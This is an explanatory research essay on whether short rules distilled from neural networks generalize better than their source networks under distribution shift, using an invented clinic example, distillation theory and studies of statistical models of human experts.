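# Do simple rules distilled from neural networks generalize better than the networks?

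## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The weights are very hard to read, so since the late 1980s researchers have tried to summarize trained networks in a form that people can read, such as a formula, a list of if-then rules or a handful of named concepts. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose ways of extracting rules, the oldest from 1988. Researchers usually want a summary because a person can check it. Some also hope that a short summary will stay accurate on data unlike the training data, where the network itself fails. If it does, it might make a good *monitor*, a separate check that raises an alarm about a model's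 behavior while the model is in use.

An invented case will help to keep the terms apart. Suppose a clinic trains a small network to predict heart disease from five facts about a patient: age, blood pressure, cholesterol, whether exercise brings on chest pain, and whether a doctor ordered a second blood test. Every training patient is between 40 and 65. An analyst then fits three lines to the network's predictions:

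- If exercise brings on chest pain and cholesterol is above 240, predict disease.
- If blood pressure is above 160, predict disease.
- Otherwise, predict no disease.

The network is the *source model* and the three lines are the *distilled rule*. The two agree on 97% of new patients aged 40 to 65. Then the clinic takes on a nursing home whose residents are all over 75. The network still produces a prediction for each of them, but its training data included no patients of that age. The rule doesn't use age, so it gives an 80-year-old the same prediction as a 50-year-old with the same readings. The rule will hold up if a given blood pressure means the same at 80 as at 50, but if older hearts fail at lower pressures, it will miss people despite its simplicity.

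### Kinds of distribution shift

The arrival of the nursing home causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Let $X$ stand for the inputs and $Y$ for the label. Most definitions depend on whether the change is in $P(X)$, how common each kind of patient is, or in $P(Y \mid X)$, how likely disease is in a patient with given readings.

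Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ alone. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its screening procedure, which may make laboratory values that a model depends on rarer. Such a shift need not hurt a model that has learned the right relation between inputs and outcome, but a model can be too simple to learn it. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, trained models to predict who smokes on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 others. In some runs the training group was younger than the test group, and this made predictions for older people worse. Gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees, beat a linear model both with and without the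 age gap. The linear model learned from the true labels rather than from a network's outputs, so the result counts against simplicity itself but does not test distillation.

The nursing home is a harder case because the training data includes nobody over 75, a problem that *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls "unseen data shift". Both the network and the rule have to extrapolate to these ages. A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new population, but here there are none. Dockès and colleagues give the similar example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no reweighting can make representative of women.

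A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is usually called concept shift or concept drift. Suppose a new drug makes high blood pressure less dangerous. The same reading now carries a smaller chance of disease, so the second line of the rule is out of date, and so is the network. COVID-19 did something like this to models that forecast how full a hospital will be, since people with milder illnesses stayed away and admissions moved toward high-risk patients. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no predictor can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) adds that, for tables of facts about people, the training data may hold little information about the target population. Short rules therefore can't withstand every distribution shift, and the useful question is which shifts they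 do withstand.

The most promising candidate is a broken *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not after the shift. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, gave twelve well-known image classifiers two artificial pictures of a lion. All twelve recognized the lion in its natural habitat. Only six recognized it on a city street, and the other six labelled it a chow chow or a Tibetan mastiff. The photographs of lions in their training data come almost entirely from reserves, zoos and the like, so grass and dirt had become part of the evidence for "lion". (A single pair of pictures shows that this happens. It doesn't show how often.)

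In the clinic, the second blood test could be a misleading cue, like the grass. Doctors there order it mostly for patients they already suspect of heart disease, so the order predicts the diagnosis very well. The nursing home routinely orders it for everyone, so the order no longer predicts the diagnosis there.

$P(Y \mid X)$ has changed if $X$ includes all the inputs, including the test order, but not if $X$ includes only the inputs that bear on the disease. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark of scientific datasets, uses "concept shift" only for a change in the causal relation. Its appendix notes that other work uses the term for a change in a merely statistical relation, such as the link between color and digit in a set of colored handwritten numerals. A predictor that leaves out the test order loses no accuracy when the pattern breaks, but leaving out inputs does not protect against the effect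 of the new drug. A short rule also may not leave out the right input. For example, "if a doctor ordered the second test, predict disease" is shorter than the analyst's three lines.

### New cases and new populations

Most tests of predictors involve no shift. The experimenter shuffles one dataset, trains on part of it and tests on the rest, so training and test patients come from the same source. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, call this out-of-sample testing. They contrast it with out-of-population testing, in which the test cases come from somewhere else, such as another region or the future. Although they are leading proponents of simple rules, they regard out-of-population testing as much harder. The more usual terms are *in distribution* and *out of distribution* (OOD).

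Much of the evidence for simple rules comes from shuffled data and doesn't necessarily apply under dataset shift. On shuffled data, a simple rule can win because a complex model has overfitted, meaning it has fitted accidents of its training sample. Overfitting is worst in small samples. More data from the same source reduces it but doesn't supply the missing 80-year-olds. For this reason, Dockès and colleagues deny that dataset shift calls for simpler models. They add that even an independently collected dataset may fail to reveal a shift, because studies tend to have trouble recruiting the same kinds of patient.

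Radiology gives some idea of how much the choice of test matters. Studies there often report an *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data, and nearly a quarter dropped by 0.1 or more on this kind of scale.

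Researchers can also create a shift within one dataset. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, trained networks on patients whose measurements lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and tested them on patients with extreme values. This is close to the clinic's problem with age, but the shift is fairly mild because the extreme patients come from the same records as the ordinary ones, with no new hospital and no change in what doctors order.

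### Accuracy and faithfulness

A distilled rule can be right in two senses. *Accuracy* is agreement with the truth. *Faithfulness*, which the older literature calls fidelity, is agreement with the source model, whether or not the model is right. If $f_R$ is the rule, $f_N$ the network and $h$ the true answer, then over a set of test cases

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[f_R(x) = h(x)], \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \Pr[f_R(x) = f_N(x)].$$

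Suppose 70 of 100 residents of the nursing home have heart disease, and the network, whose predictions depend mostly on the second blood test, predicts disease for all 100. The one-line rule about the test order makes the same predictions, so it is 100% faithful and, like the network, 70% accurate. The analyst's three-line rule flags 65 of the 70 sick residents and clears 25 of the 30 healthy ones, so it is 90% accurate. It agrees with the network only on the 70 residents it flags, 65 sick and 5 healthy, so it is 70% faithful. Both rules were almost perfectly faithful on patients under 65.

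Faithfulness limits how much a rule's accuracy can differ from its network's. A rule and a network can differ in accuracy only on cases where their predictions differ, so the gap between their accuracies can't exceed one minus the faithfulness. If a rule agrees with its network on 97% of a set of cases, their accuracies on that set differ by at most three percentage points. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose full rule list always matches the network, so the list has exactly the network's accuracy and makes the same errors. A rule can therefore generalize much better than its network only if its predictions often differ from the network's.

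Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Where the network errs, a rule can match the network or the truth, but not both. Zhou resolved the dilemma by separating two projects. Someone who extracts rules *using* networks wants an accurate, readable predictor, so fidelity to the network doesn't matter. Someone who extracts rules *for* networks wants to know how the network works. Accuracy is then irrelevant, and a rule more accurate than the network is unwelcome because it can't show how the network arrives at its mistakes. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, revived the argument for present-day work and denied that any coherent middle ground exists. Monitoring may be an exception, because a case is worth checking when the network and a fairly accurate rule disagree on it.

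Bewley also stressed that a faithfulness score applies only to the data it was measured on. In earlier work on simulated driving, Bewley and colleagues had fitted decision trees to the actions of driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. When a tree controls the car, its small deviations lead to situations that the original program seldom met, and the score did not measure how well the tree handles those.

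In this literature, "accuracy" can mean faithfulness, as defined above. For example, the search procedure of Kodavanti and colleagues maximizes what they call an accuracy objective, which they define as the share of cases on which the rules match the network.

### Summaries of outputs and summaries of internals

Distillation methods also differ in what information they take from the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the field's traditional labels: *pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and describe its outputs in terms of its inputs, *decompositional* methods extract rules for the individual units inside it and then combine them, and *eclectic* methods mix the two approaches. The later sections label each study with the plainer terms "output-based" for pedagogical and "internals-based" for decompositional.

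*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, an output-based method from the 1990s that grows a decision tree from the network's own labels. At each branching point, TREPAN generates additional cases by drawing each input's value from its distribution in the training data, and has the network label them. It then picks the question that best separates the classes. It extends the tree first where doing so could most increase the tree's faithfulness to the network.

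In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) instead extracted rules from inside an image classifier. They searched for rules of the form "at least M of these N inputs are active" that predict when a single neuron fires. For one neuron, a 5-of-13 rule had an error of 0.025%, a 3-of-4 rule 0.043%, and a single-condition rule 0.13%, all measured against the network. In the inner layers they often found no rule that was both short and faithful to the network, while rules for the final layer could reach 99% accuracy using three of 128 units.

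In the clinic example, the three-line rule describes the network's outputs almost perfectly for patients under 65, because doctors order the second test when they see chest pain and high cholesterol. But the rule is quite wrong about how the network produces those outputs, which depend on the test order. More testing on similar patients would not reveal this. An analyst who looked inside the network might discover its reliance on the test order before the nursing home's patients arrived, but inspection can also mislead, since a correct account of a few neurons may explain little about the final prediction.

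### The three-way comparison

If a distilled rule beats its network after a shift, the distillation may be responsible, or any three-line rule might have done as well. To tell which, a study needs a *directly learned rule*, which has the same form but which the experimenter fits to the true labels without the network. In the clinic, the analyst would fit a three-line rule to the training patients' actual diagnoses. If that rule also scores 90% in the nursing home, using the network did not improve the rule's accuracy there.

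Craven and Shavlik made an early comparison of this kind. On records of 303 heart-disease patients, their networks classified about 84.5% of unseen cases correctly, and the trees that TREPAN extracted from the networks about 81.8%. Trees learned directly from the patient records reached 71.0% with one standard algorithm and 74.6% with another that, like TREPAN, allows "M of N" questions. Extracting a tree from the network was therefore about seven points more accurate than learning a tree of similar form directly. In their three other domains, the networks were also the most accurate, followed by the extracted trees and then the direct trees. One likely reason the extracted trees did better than the direct ones is that a direct tree has fewer patients to learn from after each split, whereas TREPAN considers at least 1,000 real or made-up cases before each split.

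Faithfulness on the heart data was 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of patients. Since the network was 2.7 points more accurate, the tree was right where the network was wrong for at most 1.6% of patients. All of these figures come from shuffled data. They are good evidence that distillation can beat direct learning, but they don't show how either tree would perform on older patients. Kodavanti and colleagues ran the comparison across a shift in the data, using the same evolutionary search once on the network's labels and once on the true labels, but they didn't report faithfulness separately.

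Few experiments bear on every part of the question. Statistical models of human experts can show that a summary beats its source, but the source is a person rather than a network. Comparisons of simple heuristics with fuller models usually have no source model, so they provide evidence about simplicity, not distillation. Rule-extraction experiments can isolate the effect of distillation if they also test a rule learned directly from the data, and faithfulness tests can show whether a summary describes the model correctly. Both kinds of evidence apply only to the kind of data tested. Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts first and then predict the label from those concepts alone, can show whether a readable intermediate step still works on shifted data, even when it wasn't distilled from another network. Detectors built on a language model's *activations*, the numbers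 it computes internally while processing an input, come closest to monitoring. The relevant comparison is between their AUROC on shifted data and that of a detector with no readable parts.

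## When a simplified copy can be more accurate than its source

A distilled rule copies its network imperfectly, which usually makes it less accurate than the network on familiar data. But the rule may also leave out something that made the network less accurate. A little algebra shows when this happens.

### The gain from leaving something out

Let $f$ be the source model's output for a case, $m$ the rule's output and $y$ the truth, all of them numbers, such as a risk between 0 and 1. Let $e = f - m$ be the part of the source's output that the rule drops. The source's error is then $y - f = (y - m) - e$. Squaring this and averaging over cases gives

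$$E[(y-f)^2] = E[(y-m)^2] - 2E[e(y-m)] + E[e^2].$$

The rule's gain is the source's mean squared error minus its own:

$$\text{gain} = E[e^2] - 2E[e(y-m)].$$

This is algebra, so it holds on any set of cases, before or after a distribution shift. The first term measures how far apart the source and the rule are. The second depends on whether adding back the dropped part would move the rule's predictions toward the correct values. Both terms can change when the data change.

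To see what the second term does, suppose an analyst adds the dropped part back with the weight $c$ that minimizes the squared error of the prediction $m + ce$. The source always uses a weight of 1. The best weight is $c = E[e(y-m)]/E[e^2]$, and the rule's gain is $(1 - 2c)\,E[e^2]$, which is zero when $c = 1/2$. With $E[e^2]$ scaled to 1, the gain is −1 if $c = 1$, when the dropped part is as useful as a well-fitted source can make it. If the dropped part has become irrelevant, $c = 0$ and the gain is +1. If its relation to the truth has reversed, so that $c = -1$, the gain is +3.

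In the clinic, suppose for simplicity that the rule gives every patient a risk of 0.5. The network adds 0.3 if a doctor ordered the second blood test and subtracts 0.3 if not, so $E[e^2]$ is 0.09. Three hospitals with different habits then give these results:

| Who gets the second test | Sick, among patients with the test | Sick, among patients without it | Network's squared error | Rule's squared error | Rule's gain |
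|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors suspect of heart disease | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Patients picked at random | 50% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| Only unclear cases, since obviously sick patients go straight to treatment | 20% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.25 | +0.27 |

The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, but this alone doesn't make dropping the cue a good bet. If the next hospital will either keep the clinic's habits or order tests at random, the rule comes out ahead on average only if random ordering is the likelier of the two. If the alternative is a full reversal, a chance above one in four is enough. (This assumes that the dropped part stays the same size. A network's outputs may swing wildly on patients unlike any in its training data, and then more is at stake.)

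*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the same expansion to prove that some copies must be more accurate than their source. The paper is about large language models trained on the labels of smaller ones, so its copy is the stronger model, but the proof doesn't depend on size. It requires the copy to be the closest match to the source within a family that contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. Under these conditions the second term can't reduce the copy's gain, which is at least $E[e^2]$. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the losses that classifiers use.

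Short rules seldom meet these conditions. Linear formulas over a fixed list of inputs form a convex family, but three-line rules don't, because a blend of two of them usually needs more lines. The truth is also rarely simple enough to express in three lines. And the guarantee covers only the population on which the analyst fitted the copy. The analyst could refit a formula to the network's outputs for the nursing home's residents without any diagnoses, but this would guarantee no improvement, because the network predicts disease for all 100 residents and the best-matching formula would too.

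### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the patterns a classifier can learn into three kinds. Noise is specific to the training sample and fails even on new cases from the same source. Spurious correlations hold on those cases but fail when the data distribution shifts, while true signal holds in both settings.

In the identity, the best weight for noise is about 0 everywhere outside the training sample, so dropping noise improves accuracy in both the clinic and the nursing home. Dropping true signal reduces accuracy in both. Only the best weight for a spurious correlation changes with the population, from about 1 in the clinic to 0 or less in the nursing home. If simple rules have an advantage specific to distribution shift, it must therefore come mainly from dropping spurious correlations.

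Limiting a rule's length removes whatever takes many words to state relative to the accuracy it adds, whether that is noise, true signal or a spurious correlation. The limit nearly always removes noise, because the accidents of a sample have nothing in common and each would need its own line. It also removes true signal when the truth is complicated. Spurious correlations can be short or long to state, so the limit may keep or remove them, and most of the disagreement about simple rules is about these correlations.

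### What a short rule can average away

The usual case for short rules concerns noise. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients from the clinic. Its predictions for any one patient will scatter, and the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}.$$

A model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and unpredictable chance. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter around that average. A flexible model tends to have low bias and high variance, while a three-line rule tends to have the opposite. Suppose that with 100 patients the flexible model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 6, while the rule has a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 1. Leaving out chance, which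 is the same for both, the rule has the lower error, 4 compared with 7. Variance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, so with 1,000 patients the variances fall to 0.6 for the flexible model and 0.1 for the rule. If the biases stay the same, the flexible model now has the lower error, 1.6 compared with 3.1.

This is the overfitting described in the previous section, and fixing it would leave the network just as dependent on the test order. The argument also applies slightly to shifted data. Networks that agree about familiar patients may vary widely in their predictions for unfamiliar ones, and a short rule avoids much of that variation, but its bias on those patients is unknown.

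Hand makes a more modest argument in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Simple classifiers typically perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and Hand argues that other uncertainties, such as drift in the population, may outweigh the difference. This is a good reason not to add much complexity for a small gain in performance, but it isn't evidence that drift affects simple classifiers less.

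Human judges have another kind of noise. A doctor who sees the same record on Monday and on Friday may estimate the patient's risk differently each time. That difference has nothing to do with the patient, so a formula fitted to the doctor's judgments can be more accurate than the doctor because it leaves the difference out. (The next section covers Goldberg's equation for this effect.) A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same record, unless its designers built in some randomness, as they do when a language model samples its words. The clinic's network therefore has no such inconsistency for a distilled rule to remove.

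Some variance remains, but it is fixed once the network is trained. A different sample of patients would have produced a network with different quirks, and so would a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A network's quirks differ from patient to patient, so a short rule can reduce them by averaging over patients. In the formal version given by *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), a copy improves on its source when its predictions match a kind of average over the sources that training could have produced. An analyst can also get much of this benefit without a rule by training an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged.

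In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) report an experiment that fits this account. They trained a second network to copy an image classifier of identical design, so in principle the copy could have matched the original exactly. With few images to copy from, it matched the original rather poorly but was more accurate. With more images, agreement rose and the copy's accuracy fell. When they copied an ensemble of three networks, however, more agreement brought slightly more accuracy, as one would expect if the ensemble had already averaged out many of the quirks. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment concerns noise, not distribution shift.

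*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) explains how an inexact copy can improve on its source in linear regression. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, the source only partly learns the minor directions, and a copy trained on its outputs learns only part of what the source learned. For example, if the source has learned 99% of its weight along a major direction and 50% along a minor one, a copy trained for the same time ends up with 98% and 25%. This helps when the minor directions hold mostly noise. But a strong spurious cue, such as a background of grass, may well lie along a major direction, and then the copy keeps it.

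### Simple and intricate spurious cues

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of which cues survive a preference for simplicity. They model a learner as if it were looking for the shortest message that conveys all the training labels. The message first describes a predictor and then corrects its mistakes, so for $N$ examples its length is

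$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe predictor $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfections cost.

This version of the clinic example uses invented numbers and training patients from several sites. A predictor that uses only the test order takes 10 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per patient. One that uses symptoms and blood pressure takes 100 bits and wastes 0.1 per patient. A third also identifies each site from quirks in its records and applies that site's ordering habits, which takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The first predictor gives the shortest message for fewer than 450 patients, and the third does for more than 9,000. The learner chooses the second only between those numbers, although it is the only one of the three that would still work at a new site.

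Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was a simple spurious cue, and a small watermark, drawn from a bank of random patterns, was a complex one. They varied how reliable and how complex the cues were and recorded the amount of data at which the networks switched from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory treats the cues as cleanly separate, which real ones often aren't.

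For a distilled rule, the analyst's limit on length has the same effect as scarce data in this theory. A very tight limit leaves only the one-line rule about the test order, a looser one leaves room for symptoms, and a very loose one leaves room for local habits too. The rule may be robust at some intermediate length, but accuracy on the clinic's own patients can't identify that length, because every added line seems to improve the rule on those patients.

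Networks are also biased toward simple features before anyone distills them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Color alone works except for polar bears, while shape almost always works but is harder to compute. In one of their experiments, every training image paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car or a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the digits across test images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it perfect. On synthetic data, networks even relied on a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy instead of more complex ones that allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks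 trained on real photographs, including a set of land and water birds, depend on only a few dimensions of the input. If a network has ignored the vehicles altogether, a rule distilled from its outputs can't recover any information about them.

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner that penalizes complexity will find the model that generalizes, provided that this model is the simplest one that fits the training data. The paper illustrates this condition with a small network that learned to reproduce its input from examples near four corners of a cube, and then also did so correctly near the other four. Networks deliberately trained to give wrong outputs at those other corners needed larger weights. But the wrong outputs were arbitrary, such as random displacements, so unsurprisingly the networks that produced them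 were more complicated. For the lion classifiers in the previous section, the wrong alternative was probably the simpler one, because grass is probably simpler to detect than a lion.

The strength of the cue matters as well. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training methods on digits with an extra pixel spuriously related to the label. The method with the stronger preference for simplicity did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that, across a range of tests, some of them out of distribution, performance tends to be higher when the strength of the preference suits the task.

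### Cues that copying adds

A copy can also pick up a spurious cue that its source never used, which the reasoning above assumes cannot happen. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) took image classifiers that recognized five kinds of wading bird and copied them into smaller networks. They stamped every image used for copying with a digit that matched the species, and stamped the test images with random digits. One source model still scored 99.6% on the test images, but the copy that learned from its outputs alone scored 24.0%, where guessing would give 20%. The source relied on the birds, but the digits predicted its outputs just as well and were easier to learn. A copying method that also matched the source's internal activity more closely reached 58.3%.

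The same could happen in the clinic. Even if the network did not use the test order, an output-based rule might, because the test order predicts the network's output among the clinic's patients. If the analyst instead makes up cases by drawing each input separately, as TREPAN does, the test order is no longer correlated with chest pain, and a rule that uses it will match the network poorly.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026) report in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* that small language models copied from larger ones fall further behind their sources out of distribution than in distribution. They attribute this to cues that the copy picks up from the data and to the source's own shortcuts. To reduce the gap, they paraphrase each training example several ways and give more weight to examples on which the source's prediction stays the same. Compared with ordinary copying, this raised average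 accuracy on shifted data by 4.34 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the average score by 14.94 points on question answering. These copies, like those of Chormai and colleagues, are small networks rather than readable rules, but they show that being smaller than its source does not by itself keep a copy from doing worse out of distribution.

### Why a better rule must disagree

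The previous section stated that the gap in accuracy between a rule and its network can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. To derive this, let $A$ be the share of cases where the rule is right and the network wrong, and $B$ the share where the network is right and the rule wrong. On all other cases they are both right or both wrong, which adds nothing to the gap. So

$$|\text{accuracy}_R - \text{accuracy}_N| = |A - B| \le A + B \le \Pr[f_R(x) \ne f_N(x)].$$

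With only two possible labels, the last two quantities are equal. In the nursing home, the three-line rule was right and the network wrong on 25 of the 100 residents, and the reverse was true for 5, so their accuracies differed by 20 percentage points and they disagreed on 30 residents. A similar limit applies to squared error, where the root-mean-square errors of the two can't differ by more than $\sqrt{E[e^2]}$.

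If a rule is 20 percentage points more accurate than its network after a shift in the data, it must disagree with the network on at least 20% of the new cases, no matter how closely it matched the network before. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) likewise defines distillation error for one stated distribution, as the rate at which the distilled model disagrees with its source.

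A copy must disagree with its source to be more accurate, but disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain, since $B$ can be larger than $A$. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely a copied language model agrees with its source and how well it performs. Two models can also agree often without one having copied the other. Stanton and colleagues point out that models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases. As a control, they suggest making a second copy from an independently trained source and checking whether it agrees with the first source as often as the first copy does. If so, the agreement comes from both models being right, not from copying.

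### The few-concepts hypothesis

Counting lines is a crude way to measure a rule's simplicity, and many people who favor readable rules have a better measure in mind. Marks, an interpretability researcher, hypothesized that classifiers generalize better if they depend only on "a small set of concepts in a reasonable ontology", meaning a few of the categories a sensible person would use to describe the world. "Chest pain on exertion" would qualify, but an arbitrary weighted sum of 4,000 numbers inside a network would not.

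Smith and colleagues expected a similar effect when they built detectors for harmful requests to a language model. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence. A detector limited to a few readable features would then learn those concepts, while one that used all of the model's activations could also learn many weak spurious correlations. Their readable detectors did worse on shifted data, as a later section describes, and they became less confident in the argument.

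They worry that the features may represent spurious patterns just as well as true ones. In an early version of their data, only the harmless requests included questions, and one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. "Contains a question mark" is a single concept that any reader understands, and so is "a doctor ordered the second test", so limiting the number of concepts gives no reason to prefer true ones to these.

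A commenter in the same discussion as Marks also raised the problem that the network's concept may only resemble the human one. Suppose the network has a feature for "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent on the available data. A rule that uses this feature would appear to depend on harmful intent. The difference between the two concepts could matter a great deal if the data shifts, but people reading the rule wouldn't see it because the feature would be labeled "harmful intent".

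Marks calls the conceptual arguments for the hypothesis "somewhat weak" and would not be surprised if limiting the number of features failed to help, even if every feature were perfectly understandable. Marks is more hopeful about having a person read the features and remove those that shouldn't matter. In the clinic, a doctor who knows that other institutions order the second test for other reasons could delete the line about it. A short rule makes that line easy to find, but recognizing that it is wrong takes knowledge from outside the training data.

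## Evidence from statistical models of human experts

Psychologists have the longest record of simple formulas outperforming a complicated source, in their case a human expert. They compare experts with two kinds of formula. They fit an *actuarial* formula to real outcomes, such as later diagnoses, which makes it a directly learned rule. They fit the other kind to the expert's own predictions, so it is a distilled rule and the closest precedent for summarizing a network.

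### Formulas fitted to outcomes

Comparisons of experts with actuarial formulas go back to Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), Meehl summarized 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did. According to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which experts had done better, and another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, disputed that one.

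*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behavior with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. Roughly half the studies showed no substantial difference. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did worse compared with the formulas when they had interview data.

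These formulas had learned from outcomes, so their success shows how badly people combine information. It isn't evidence about distillation.

### Goldberg's models of psychologists

Often nobody has the outcomes. A psychologist at a suicide prevention center estimates the risk that each caller will attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a judge's predictions could improve without any outcome data. The method is to collect the judge's ratings of many cases, fit a linear regression that predicts those ratings from the information the judge saw, and then use the regression in place of the judge. (Psychologists call this bootstrapping, a word that statisticians use for something else.)

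Goldberg tested the method on profiles that Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The correct answers were known, because every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. According to clinical lore, the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile, so a formula that only added up single scores should have done badly.

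Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, then correlated the ratings and the regression's predictions each with the diagnoses. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Sum of three scores minus two others | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | 0.43 |
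| Most accurate judge | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 judges' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Typical judge | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a judge | 0.16 |
| Least accurate judge | 0.14 |

The typical model beat the typical judge by only 0.03, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The advantage also held on profiles not used to fit the regressions. When Goldberg fitted them on half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the model was more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. This fell to 79% when he fitted them on 123 profiles and to 72% when he fitted them on 86.

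Models trained to copy the psychologists were still much less accurate than models trained on the diagnoses. Even the crude formula in the second row, which adds or subtracts five of the scores and ignores the rest, was more accurate than every judge and every model of a judge.

### Where the gain comes from

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from earlier work on the "lens model", a framework that treats the judgment and the truth as two separate functions of the same information. It involves two regressions on the 11 scores, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The model's gain over the judge, measured as the difference between their correlations with the truth, is

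$$\text{gain} = G\,R_e\,(1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}.$$

The four quantities are all correlations, and for the typical judge they had these values:

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnosis and the regression's prediction of it. It measures how far a linear formula can predict the diagnosis at all (0.46).
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's model (0.77).
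- $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the scores much as the best formula does (0.68).
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from their own formula tend to be in the right direction (0.08).

The model by itself has a correlation of $G R_e$ with the truth, here 0.31. The first term of the equation is what the judge loses by departing from the formula, and the second is what the judge gains from it. With Goldberg's values the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, so the gain should be about 0.026. The gain that Goldberg measured was 0.028. (The small discrepancy arises because the inputs are averages over 29 people.)

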